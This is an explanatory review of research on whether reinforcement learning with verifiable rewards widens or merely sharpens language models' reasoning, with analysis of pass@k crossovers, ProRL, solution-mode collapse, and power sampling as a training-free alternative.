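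The ratio of 48 to 175 also overstates how one-sided the training was. ProRL's starting model had already solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions, so there were many more to lose than to gain. The trained model failed on 6.8% of those 2,563 and solved 5.7% of the rest. The rest were presumably much harder, so a gain of nearly 6% isn't trivial, although total coverage still fell.

Wu and colleagues compared the perplexity of stronger models' solutions under the base model and ProRL. On the OlympiadBench questions that ProRL solved and the base model did not, training made DeepSeek-R1's solutions more likely, lowering their perplexity from 1.41 to 1.28. On AIME 2024 questions that neither model solved, training made Claude Sonnet 4's solutions less likely, raising their perplexity from 8.76 to 14.91.

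### ProRL's claim of expansion

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is one of the main examples supporting the view that RL can expand what a model can solve. Sun and colleagues report that its developers found such an expansion after long RL training on tasks where the starting model does poorly, specifically two-dimensional letter puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated tasks. Wu and colleagues describe the broader argument that RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more frequent in specialised fields where the base model was already well trained, but can substantially expand reasoning elsewhere.

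ProRL adds several safeguards to GRPO to keep the model exploring during a long run. For example, it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model and periodically replaces that copy with a newer one. Four of ProRL's eight authors also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash?*, so people who knew the method well took part in the re-evaluation.

ProRL's starting model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so whatever it gained or lost is relative to a distilled model, not a base model.

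Answer format also complicated the comparison. ProRL had learned the format the checking program required by training on Reasoning Gym tasks, but the starting model often used a different one. It might write "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" where the program accepted only "3 × 11 × 17", or put spaces between the letters of a palindrome. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and made the program accept such answers. The two models then compared as follows on some of the tasks.

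| Reasoning Gym task | One attempt: starting model / ProRL | Largest number of attempts | Coverage: starting model / ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12% / 96% | 2,048 | 100% / 100% |
| Dice probabilities | 0% / 18% | 8,192 | 100% / 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% / 88% | 4,096 | 90% / 100% |
| arc_1d (transforming rows of digits) | 1% / 4% | 2,048 | 57% / 68% |
| boxnet (planning) | 2% / 10% | 16,384 | 35% / 49% |
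| Counting legs | 4% / 28% | 1,024 | 40% / 30% |
| Family relationships | 14% / 84% | 1,024 | 100% / 88% |

Hard graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour, is the clearest case of sharpening. Training raised accuracy from 12% to 96%, a large practical improvement, but the starting model could solve every problem within 2,048 attempts. On dice problems, the starting model failed all of its first four attempts at each question, and someone who stopped there would have called ProRL's success a new ability.

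ProRL kept its lead on the three tasks in the middle of the table, but they aren't equally good evidence of expansion. On graph colouring with 20 vertices, the starting model's coverage was still rising steeply, from 41% at 1,024 attempts to 76% at 2,048 and 90% at 4,096, and it would probably have caught up with more attempts. (Doubling the attempts should raise 41% to at most about 65% on average, so the figures are noisy.) On boxnet, the two curves stayed roughly parallel. Between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts, the starting model gained 9 points and ProRL gained 13. This looks more like a lasting difference, at least for any practical number of attempts.

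Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons for such gains. The starting model may carry out the individual operations correctly but rarely combine them all in one answer, and RL rewards the few attempts that do. Alternatively, training may still have improved the format in ways that the more lenient checking program didn't cover. They haven't tested either explanation. The losses on the last two tasks are as real as the gains, and measuring only a single attempt would have missed them.

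### How far the conclusion reaches

The machine learning conference NeurIPS (2025) made Yue and colleagues' paper a runner-up for its best paper award. The award committee said the paper shows that RLVR improves sampling efficiency "without expanding the reasoning capacity already present in base models". Yue and colleagues make an almost equally strong claim in their abstract, where they call the trained models' abilities "bounded by the base model".

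Yue and colleagues are more careful on their project page, where they deny having claimed that RL can't go beyond the base model and don't rule out that larger models and more training data would change the result. They roughly estimate that, with millions of samples, RL might find a correct answer that has a 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 chance, but almost certainly won't find one that has a 1 in 10 billion chance. On this view, the limit depends on how many samples a developer can draw during training.

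Yue and colleagues explain the limit by comparing language models with DeepMind's Go programs, which discovered strategies that no human had taught them. They point out that there are vastly more possible texts than Go games, and that a language model that began with random text would never earn a reward. Pretraining solves this by making sensible answers likely. But it also means that nearly every attempt resembles something the model would have written anyway, and an attempt that departs from what pretraining made likely usually turns into nonsense and fails. They suggest better exploration, or letting the model interact with tools over several turns, as ways to overcome the limit.

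One reasonable objection is that Yue and colleagues' own training runs, which lasted a few hundred steps, may have been too short. Sun and colleagues found that on hard problems a model can go about 450 steps with almost no success before it suddenly improves, so a shorter run would have missed the change. They add that a model trained on a large mixed set gets few attempts at each hard problem, and that the few it learns to solve are hard to see in an average score. However, longer training isn't enough by itself. Wu and colleagues tracked a DAPO run on the 1.5B distilled model and found that coverage of OlympiadBench fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 steps, while gains on some other tests appeared midway and then disappeared.

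The models in the main experiments were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and a larger model might explore more productively. In a talk at NeurIPS, Yue and colleagues presented a preliminary test of Magistral-Medium, which Mistral trained by RLVR alone, and reported the same pattern. They considered the model close to the frontier in reasoning. But one preliminary result can't settle the question for larger models, and they limited their conclusion to current RLVR in the open-source community.

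A third doubt concerns the kind of task. Developers include large amounts of competition mathematics and short programs in pretraining, so a base model is fairly likely to find the solution by chance. Wu and colleagues' results give this some support, since 39 of ProRL-1.5B-v2's 48 gains came from outside mathematics. But so did 113 of its 175 losses, so a less familiar field doesn't guarantee expansion.

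The distinction between sharpening and expansion may matter least for long tasks. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, all of which must be right, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts, so it can't do it in any realistic number of attempts. If training on shorter tasks raises the success rate of each step to 99%, the model will complete the long task 82% of the time. Training has only made correct steps more frequent, but the model can now do a task that it couldn't do before.

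## Why can a trained model solve fewer problems than its base when both get many attempts?

Yue and colleagues' curves cross when training makes some problems easier and others harder, and the success rates on those problems determine how many attempts it takes. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. With k attempts at each problem:

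base coverage = 1 − (0.7^k + 0.98^k) / 2

trained coverage = (1 − 0.1^k) / 2

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 6 | 7 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.16 | 0.498 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Trained model | 0.45 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The trained model has almost nothing left to gain after two attempts, while the base model keeps getting more chances at B.

The curves can cross even if B stays solvable. If training only halves the success rate on B, to 1%, the base model takes the lead at eight attempts and is ahead by 0.93 to 0.82 at a hundred. By 500 attempts, both models solve almost everything. So a problem that the trained model seems unable to solve may only need more attempts.

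### Are the crossings real?

The estimates for 100 and 101 attempts come from the same samples, so chance results on a few problems can shift the curve across a wide range of k, the number of attempts. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) therefore tests the difference between the two curves at all values of k together. The test randomly reweights the problems thousands of times to calculate an uncertainty band around the difference at each k. A crossing counts as real only if the entire band is above zero at some k and below zero at a larger k.

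Yang applied this test to nine public RL-trained models at output limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens. Only one passed, narrowly, and none did after correcting for multiple tests. Three of the four models that Yue and colleagues used as main examples failed, although the curves visibly cross for all four. But failing the test is weak evidence against a crossing, because small deficits are hard to detect. Yang estimates that a test using 1,000 problems with 256 attempts each would detect a deficit like ProRL's only 21% of the time, and that reaching 80% would take about 8,000 problems.

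The output limit also affects whether the crossing appears. On one set of 1,000 problems, the RL-trained DeepScaleR-1.5B never fell behind its starting model when answers were limited to 8,000 tokens. It fell behind at 16,000 without passing the test, and passed the test at 32,000. The 8,000-token limit hid the crossing because it cut off 31% of the starting model's answers but only 12% of DeepScaleR's.

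The best evidence comes from 1,060 competition problems that do not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data, with a 32,000-token limit. DeepScaleR led its base by 7.6 points with one attempt per problem but trailed it by 2.0 with 128. ProRL-1.5B led its base by 11.4 points with one attempt and trailed it by 2.1 with 128. Both reversals passed the test. Two 7B models showed no reliable loss. At 128 attempts, AceReason-Nemotron was still ahead of its base and Skywork-OR1 was level with its own. All four models had started from distilled models.

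Yang also trained a true base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and measured the results with up to 4,096 attempts on 3,000 new problems. All four GRPO runs fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts. At 4,096 attempts, they solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, while a model trained by SFT on written solutions solved 24 more. The GRPO deficits are at most 0.6% of the problems, and only one of the four crossings below the base model passed the strict test.

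### Which problems does training lose?

GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, so most of its updates come from easier problems. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, argue that this raises accuracy on easier problems but harms it on the hardest. They grouped problems by how many times Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved them in 256 attempts, then trained the model with GRPO. Its success rate rose by 36.6 points on training problems it had solved 65 to 128 times, but by 0.6 points on those it had solved one to four times.

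That is stronger evidence that training fails to improve performance on hard problems than that it makes performance worse. Kim and colleagues also report that 16.7% of the test questions the base model solved one to four times were never solved after training. But even if training changed nothing, a question solved once in 256 attempts would have a 37% chance of no success in the next 256. If counts of one, two, three and four were equally common, about 14% of these questions would drop to zero by chance.

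Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calls this reversal "pass@k inversion" and traces it to "boundary problems", which the base model solves in fewer than 10% of attempts but has more than a 40% chance of solving at least once in 256. In theory, RL with exact knowledge of the average reward would make every correct answer more likely, however rare. But in practice, RL samples groups of eight attempts, which usually contain no rare solutions. Updates from other problems change the same weights and may make a rare solution even rarer before training rewards it.

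Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO three times on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. Average accuracy rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 68.3%. That drop is about the size of the variation between runs, and on MATH-500 coverage rose slightly. On a separate set of 3,000 problems, Zhou reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary problems. But an appendix gives only 201 losses among all problems, which should include the boundary ones. The mechanism is plausible, but we can't tell from these counts how much damage it does.

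Yang's data suggest that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. The starting model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts, but ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On average, solve rates on hard problems improved. The loss at large k came from a small minority that the trained model stopped solving, 33 of the 1,060 for both ProRL and DeepScaleR.

On these 33 problems, the trained models usually finished their answers in the required format, but on a typical problem more than half of the answers were the same wrong one. One problem required DeepScaleR or ProRL to account for overlapping corner regions. The model identified the overlap, then questioned it and returned to the simpler wrong answer, which it gave in 125 of 128 attempts. Yang also gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of correct solutions to nine problems it had stopped solving. ProRL completed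 only 17% of these partial solutions correctly, and it still never solved five of the nine problems.

Yang notes that the crossings disappear when these problems are left out. This had to happen at the largest k, because the excluded problems are by definition all the ones that the base model solved and the trained model didn't. The repeated wrong answers are better evidence, because bad luck alone wouldn't explain why the trained model keeps giving the same one.

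### Fewer kinds of solution

Training can also narrow the range of solutions a model tries. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) points out that a reward for correct answers treats all correct solutions the same, so it doesn't favour keeping several. In Yang's GRPO runs, the average number of distinct answers per problem fell from 18.2 to about 4, compared with 8.6 after SFT. Many of the lost answers were presumably wrong, so the drop doesn't necessarily reduce coverage. It does when a lost answer was the only correct one the model ever gave.

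In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) studied the number puzzle Countdown because a program can list every solution. The task is to reach a target using each given number once, such as making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, another RL algorithm, and sampled 320 answers per puzzle.

| Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown | Accuracy | Pass@256 | Share of all solutions found |
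|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Between steps 50 and 275, the model's range of solutions fell by two thirds and its coverage by a third. It still solved more puzzles than the base model, which rarely wrote an answer in a valid format. Comparing only the first and last rows would show coverage improving and miss the decline after step 50.

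The narrowing happened mostly at the first step. When Zhou and Li supplied just an opening such as "4 ×", the late model's success rate with solutions of that kind rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. The model could still complete some of these solutions, but it rarely started them on its own. A correct opening helped much less in Yang's experiment, perhaps because competition problems have many more places to go wrong. Zhou and Li also found that later steps matter more in long mathematical solutions.

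### Overtraining

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the explanation is repeated training on problems the model can already solve. If a problem has success rate p, a small increase in p raises its pass@k at the rate:

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

When k = 256 and p = 1/8, the derivative of pass@k with respect to p is about 4 × 10⁻¹³, so further training on the problem can't usefully raise pass@256. It can still make the model's most common solutions even more common, with side effects on other problems. Most RLVR updates come from problems like this, because one success in a group of eight attempts suggests a success rate high enough to make success in 256 attempts nearly certain.

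Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data). Between epochs 5 and 20, average accuracy on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

A problem counts as solvable if the model solves it at least once in 256 attempts. Of 976 held-out problems, the base model solved 711 and failed 265. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of those 265. By epoch 20, it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the 711. The total therefore fell by 114, even though the trained model solved 38 problems that the base model had not.

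It is less clear how many of those 38 are new abilities. Only 17 had more than one success, and only three had five or more, the number at which Yuan and colleagues consider luck unlikely. By the same standard, 32 of the losses were unlikely to be luck. They also count 68 problems that the model solved at two or more consecutive checkpoints, but this doesn't rule out bad luck in the base model's only test. If training left a problem's success rate at 1 in 256, the base model would have a 37% chance of failing every attempt, and the trained model would then often solve it at consecutive checkpoints.

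A second experiment trained only on problems for which the current group of eight answers contained a particular number of successes. Training only on groups with no successes raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult tests. Training on groups with more successes tended to lower pass@256, and by more as the number of successes rose. Unlike GRPO, the training method in this experiment gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group average, so the model could learn from all-wrong groups by making those answers less likely.

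This is good evidence that the choice of training problems affects coverage. It is weaker evidence of expansion, because a model that fails all eight attempts at a problem may still be able to solve it. A model with a 99% chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts would still fail all eight about 87% of the time. The experiments also used single runs of one model.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) similarly concludes that learning hard problems can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't before, but makes it forget easier ones. This forgetting hides the gains on heavily trained subjects, but the model forgets less on less familiar tasks, and pass@k can rise.

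### The price theorem

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves that under certain assumptions a gain in accuracy always has a cost. In Liu's model, a language model chooses one of several strategies at random, and each strategy has a fixed chance of solving each problem. RL changes only how often it chooses each strategy:

new weight of strategy j ∝ old weight × exp(τ × f_j)

Here f_j is the strategy's average success over all problems, and τ is the amount of training. The key assumption, exclusive specialisation, is that for each strategy there is some problem that only it can solve. Since the weights must add up to 1, choosing one strategy more often means choosing another less often, which makes the model less likely to solve the problems that only the other strategy can solve.

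Suppose strategy A always solves nine problems out of ten but never the tenth, and strategy B always solves the tenth but no others. The base model uses A 80% of the time and B 20%. Training changes this to 99% and 1%. Single-attempt accuracy rises from 74% to 89%, but with 50 attempts per problem the base model will almost certainly solve all ten, while the trained model has only a 39% chance of solving the tenth.

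The first assumption guarantees that the trained model does worse on some problem, but not that the two models' curves will cross. To guarantee a crossing, Liu also assumes that the base model's hardest problems can be solved only by strategies with below-average success. Training then makes those problems even harder, so the base model must score higher at a large enough k. If a strong strategy can also solve the hardest problems, the curves need not cross.

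The loss can disappear when strategies don't specialise exclusively. Liu gives an example with three strategies, each the best at one of three problems. The third strategy is nearly as good as the other two on their problems and far better than them on its own, so moving weight to it raises average success without lowering success on any problem.

The theorem is correct for this model, but Liu's conclusion that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" mostly restates the model's assumptions. It treats the strategies and their success rates as fixed, which rules out learning a new method or getting better at an old one. Liu trained no language model and checked the theory only against published curves, including Zhou's. Nobody has shown that real models' strategies are exclusive in this way. The theory is also hard to refute with pass@k curves alone, because if a trained model stays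 ahead at every measured budget, a defender can say that the curves cross at a larger one.

### A model whose coverage rose

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) report a case in which the trained model did not fall behind its base when both got many attempts. They followed OLMo-2-1B through 13 RLVR checkpoints on GSM8K. Accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and coverage at 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They conclude that training only sharpened what the model already knew.

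Coverage rose from 121 to 124 of the 128 test problems, and a difference of three could easily be luck. The comparison also starts at step 200 of RLVR on an instruction-tuned model, not at a base model. It does show that the model could already solve nearly all these problems early in the run, which fits sharpening. But the rise doesn't show whether the model learned to solve three new problems or sharpening alone raised coverage by making rare successes more common.

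As further evidence, they planted arithmetic errors in solutions, for example by adding 3 to a number, and trained simple classifiers to detect the errors from the model's internal activations. The classifiers did about equally well at every checkpoint. This suggests that RLVR didn't change how the model represents such errors, but a model could learn a better way to set up a word problem without changing how it represents arithmetic errors.

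Other trained models also stay ahead of their base models, at least when attempts are limited. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), GRPO raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's score on five tests from 19.2% to 42.6% with one attempt and from 62.7% to 69.4% with 32. The trained model's lead shrank from 23 points to 7, and the base model might still overtake it with more than 32 attempts.

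### Training that preserves coverage

The most direct remedy is to reward a group of attempts if any of them succeeds, instead of rewarding each attempt separately. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) transforms the group's rewards so that training maximises pass@k. Higher values of k led the model to solve more and harder problems, and lowering k during training improved both pass@1 and pass@k. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that rewarding pass@k made outputs more varied and then improved single answers.

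The same objective can lower average accuracy. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a toy example with an easy problem, solved 86% of the time, and a hard one, solved 10% of the time. Training for pass@10 weights each problem by 10(1 − p)⁹, where p is its solve rate. The weight is 3.9 for the hard problem and about 0.0000002 for the easy one. If the two problems need nearly opposite changes to the model's weights, a training step makes the model better at the hard one and worse at the easy one, and average accuracy falls while pass@10 rises.

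Other methods change which problems the model trains on. Zhou's base anchoring applies GRPO only to problems the base model solves at least once in eight attempts, and keeps the trained model close to the base on the rest. Yuan and colleagues' boundary gating instead gives the most weight to problems with no successes in the current group and skips those with four or more. The Gibbs-Gap method is a different training algorithm, tested in a single run.

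| Method and test | One attempt: base / GRPO / new method | Many attempts: base / GRPO / new method |
|---|---|---|
| Base anchoring, Omni-MATH | 10.2 / 25.1 / 29.0 | 69.1 / 68.3 / 73.0 (256 attempts) |
| Boundary gating, MATH-500 | 64.5 / 77.5 / 75.6 | 96.2 / 93.0 / 96.6 (256) |
| Boundary gating, AIME 2025 | 7.4 / 10.8 / 9.9 | 53.3 / 46.7 / 63.3 (256) |
| Gibbs-Gap, five tests | 19.2 / 42.6 / 46.6 | 62.7 / 69.4 / 73.9 (32) |

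Boundary gating gives up a little accuracy for its coverage, while the other two methods improve both. The most impressive-looking result, on AIME, is a gain of three problems over the base model on a test of only 30. Oddly, two methods that treat hard problems in nearly opposite ways both work. Both avoid ordinary GRPO updates on problems where successes are rare.

Simpler measures also help. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments with a related RL method, stopping after 5 epochs instead of 20 raised pass@256 on Minerva from 77.9% to 79.4% but lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. Zhou and Li mixed some of the weights from step 50 back into their late Countdown model, which increased the share of solutions it found by 37% without reducing accuracy. If earlier weights can restore the missing solutions this easily, training probably had not erased the skills behind them.

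### What a crossing proves

With 128 attempts per problem, DeepScaleR solved 12 problems that its starting model never solved, and failed on 33 that its starting model did solve. If a base model overtakes its trained version as attempts increase, and the result passes a test like Yang's, then training made some problems harder for the model under that prompt and output limit. DeepScaleR may also have learned new abilities, which could explain some of its 12 gains. The result doesn't make a trained model a worse choice for someone who wants one answer or can't tell which of 128 answers is right.

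If the base model never overtakes the trained one, that proves even less. One RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-1.5B was still 38 points ahead of its base model at 128 attempts, but the base model had failed to finish 78% of its answers, so much of the lead may come from the trained model learning to end its answers. To find out whether a gain is a new ability, researchers would have to sample the base model many more times on each problem that only the trained model solved.

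## How much of the reinforcement-learning gain can be had without training the base model?

If RLVR mostly makes a base model's own good answers more frequent, a different way of sampling might do the same without changing the weights. The simplest option is to lower the temperature. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed a more elaborate method, power sampling, and reported that it came close to GRPO on mathematics.

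### Power sampling and low temperature

Power sampling draws whole answers. The chance of drawing an answer x is proportional to the base model's probability for it, raised to a power α:

p_α(x) = p(x)^α / Σ p(x′)^α, summed over all possible answers x′

Karan and Du mostly used α = 4. At that setting, if one answer is twice as probable as another under the base model, power sampling makes it 16 times as probable.

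Sampling at a temperature of 1/4 also raises probabilities to the fourth power, but one token at a time, without accounting for the answers each token leads to. Suppose an answer can begin with token *a* (probability 0.6) or token *b* (0.4). Token *a* leads to two possible answers, each with a probability of 0.3, while token *b* always leads to the same answer, which has a probability of 0.4.

| Method | Weight of a | Weight of b | Chance of a | Chance of b |
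|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 40% |
| Temperature 1/4 | 0.6⁴ = 0.1296 | 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 | 84% | 16% |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ = 0.0162 | 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 | 39% | 61% |

The most probable single answer begins with b, but low temperature makes that answer rarer. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a model asked for 2 + 2 guesses 60% of the time and plans 40% of the time. Guesses are right 55% of the time and plans 95%. Overall, the model is right 71% of the time with ordinary sampling, 74% at a temperature of 1/4 and 86% with power sampling.

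Power sampling can also move probability away from a correct solution, because it treats every wording as a separate answer. It would do so here if the two answers after *a* were wordings of the same correct solution.

### The Markov chain and its cost

Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du used a Markov chain, a procedure that repeatedly revises one answer at random. At each step, the program picks a position in the text, regenerates everything after it, and replaces the old version with the new one with probability:

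min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new | old)])

Here q(new | old) is the chance of proposing the new version from the old one. The sum over all answers cancels out, and after enough steps the results follow the power distribution. Karan and Du built answers in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten revision steps after each block. The method needs no training data, reward or answer key.

The method generates about NT/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where N is the number of steps per block, T is the number of tokens in the answer and B is the number of tokens in a block. For Karan and Du's average answer of 679 tokens, that is 8.84 times as many. Running time increases even more, because each step has to finish before the next can start. In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) found that the method took 18 to 28 times as long as ordinary sampling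 on two Qwen2.5 models.

### The original comparison with GRPO

On MATH-500, power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.6% to 74.8% without training, while a version trained with GRPO scored 78.5%. Power sampling therefore achieved 87% of GRPO's gain, but the 49.6% baseline came from sampling at temperature 1. At temperature 0.25, the untrained model scored 69.0%, which is about two thirds of GRPO's gain, and power sampling added 5.8 points.

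The GRPO models had trained only on mathematics. On HumanEval, the programming test, power sampling scored 57.3% and GRPO scored 53.7% with the same base model. This shows that power sampling works on more than one kind of task, but a model trained by RL on programming would be a fairer comparison. The largest difference, 73.2% for power sampling against 13.4% for GRPO, came from Phi-3.5-mini, an instruction-tuned model. GRPO had lowered its programming score and barely changed its mathematics score, so that training run probably went badly. The paper also lists identical starting scores for two different Qwen models on both HumanEval and GPQA, which looks like a copying error. Azizi and colleagues measured 64.0% for Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval, while Karan and Du list 32.9%.

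Power sampling avoided one drawback of RL, which can reduce the variety of a model's answers. With several attempts per MATH-500 problem, power sampling solved more problems than the GRPO model, and with enough attempts it solved as many as the base model. Ji and colleagues found that 62.5% of answers were duplicates with their version of power sampling, compared with 83.3% with GRPO.

### Faster samplers

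Ji and colleagues showed that the power distribution's probability for the next token is the low-temperature probability multiplied by a correction for what follows, then rescaled. The correction is the sum of p^α over all possible continuations. In the example with a and b, it is 0.5⁴ + 0.5⁴ = 0.125 for a and 1 for b. Their program estimates the correction by trying a few continuations of each candidate. In the slowest case, this cut the time per problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 minutes.

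Azizi and colleagues instead generate many candidate answers in parallel. At intervals, their method, Power-SMC, discards candidates that fit the power distribution poorly and copies those that fit it well. It took only about 1.5 times as long as ordinary sampling, although every candidate still requires computation.

In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the Markov chain but skipped blocks in which the model was confident about every token. This made sampling up to 12.6 times faster. For each test, they report the best result from several confidence thresholds, which slightly inflates the accuracy.

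| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, temperature 1 | 49.6% | 49.8% | Karan and Du |
| Temperature 0.25 | 69.0% | 62.8% | Karan and Du |
| Power sampling, Markov chain | 74.8% | 70.6% | Karan and Du |
| Power sampling, trial continuations | 75.8% | 70.8% | Ji and colleagues |
| Power-SMC | 76.1% | 71.5% | Azizi and colleagues |
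| Markov chain with skipped blocks | 75.8% | 71.2% | Guo and colleagues |
| Majority vote over 16 answers | 78.9% | 67.0% | Ji and colleagues |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 74.0% | Karan and Du |

On the first model, a plain majority vote scored higher than every power sampler and slightly higher than GRPO. Combining majority voting with power sampling may not help, however. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) warns that sharpening can damage majority voting, because repeated samples may produce the same mistake.

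Ji and colleagues also applied their sampler to DeepSeek-Math-7B before and after GRPO training. The sampler raised the model's MATH-500 score from 36.2% to 46.4% before the training, but only from 49.2% to 50.2% after it. We would expect this if GRPO had already done much of the same sharpening.

### Do the samplers reach their target?

With unlimited compute, these samplers would draw from the power distribution, apart from the effects of shortcuts such as skipping blocks. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) argues that at realistic budgets they remain far from it. In a run of Power-SMC with 64 candidates, about eight held nearly all the weight after 64 tokens, and the finished answers had only six distinct beginnings among them. At α = 4, the Markov chain mostly moved to more probable text and then stayed there. One of the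 paper's main comparisons uses a single MATH-500 question, but it identifies a general cause, which is that the probabilities of long passages differ by such large factors that the most probable passage dominates at almost any power above 1.

If so, a cruder method should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues generated 16 low-temperature answers at once and, every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable and copied them. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, this method scored 70.0%, against 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low temperature alone. Best-of-n scored 67.2% when it ranked complete answers by average log-probability per token. On GPQA, the science test, the cruder method did worse than Power-SMC on all three models, but best-of-n did slightly better than both. The comparison doesn't include accuracy for the original Markov chain.

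Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution directly, using the base model's log-probability as the reward. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short answers. Adding a token can't raise an answer's probability, so short answers tend to be the most probable. For this model, the samplers seem to work partly because they don't match the power distribution accurately. The instruction-tuned version didn't collapse and scored 78.4%, compared with 75.4% with low-temperature sampling.

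This criticism affects the explanation of the gain more than its size. A program that searches for probable text still added about 7 points to Qwen2.5-7B's low-temperature score, without an answer key or any change to the weights.

### When are probable answers correct?

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, derive a condition for sharpening to help on a given problem:

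change in accuracy per unit of α = Cov(correctness, log p(x))

The covariance is taken over answers drawn at the current α. It is positive if correct answers tend to be more probable than wrong ones, and negative if the model's most probable answer is a common mistake. When it is negative, more sharpening makes the mistake more frequent. As a check, power sampling was applied to a model with random weights. Its answers became more probable under the model, but its accuracy stayed at zero.

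They also found that fine-tuning can preserve the benefit of power sampling even when the model then answers without it. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own power-sampled answers to 500 problems, without grading the answers or adding outside solutions. At low temperature, the fine-tuned model scored 72.2% on MATH-500. The original scored 68.3% at low temperature and 71.4% with power sampling.

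### Harder problems

Zhang and colleagues compared power sampling with RL-trained versions of three base models. On MATH-500 it improved all three but recovered only 18% of the RL gain for Qwen3-4B-Base, 19% for Qwen3-8B-Base and 27% for Llama-3.2-3B. Karan and Du's figure of 87% is higher partly because they sampled their baseline at temperature 1, while Zhang and colleagues used 0.6. But Karan and Du's method still recovered 61% of the gain when measured from their own low-temperature score. Zhang and colleagues also used different models and a different RL run, which improved Qwen3-4B-Base by 13 points.

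The improvement came from more reliably solving problems the model could already solve some of the time. In eight attempts at each of the 500 problems, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 408 at least once without power sampling and 400 with it. Only two of those 400 were problems it had not solved without power sampling.

On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent gain:

| Model and test | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | After RL |
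|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

Tomihari and Sato's condition offers a likely explanation. A model that solves a tenth of the problems puts most of its probability on wrong answers, and one of these may be more probable than any correct answer. The sampler also produced more broken text. The share of AIME responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. Repetitive text is highly predictable, so a search for probable text can easily get stuck in it.

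The test may also have put the method at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues kept the original 16 blocks and ten steps per block but raised the token limit from 3,072 to 8,192. If they divided the limit evenly, as Karan and Du did, each block had 512 tokens instead of 192, so the method made fewer revisions per token. Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusion to this configuration.

### One opening word

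Zhang and colleagues then looked for other ways to reproduce the RL gain on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. RL had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on them from 10.00% to 19.32% and changed how the model wrote. The trained model usually opened with "Alright, I have this problem" and wrote "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model.

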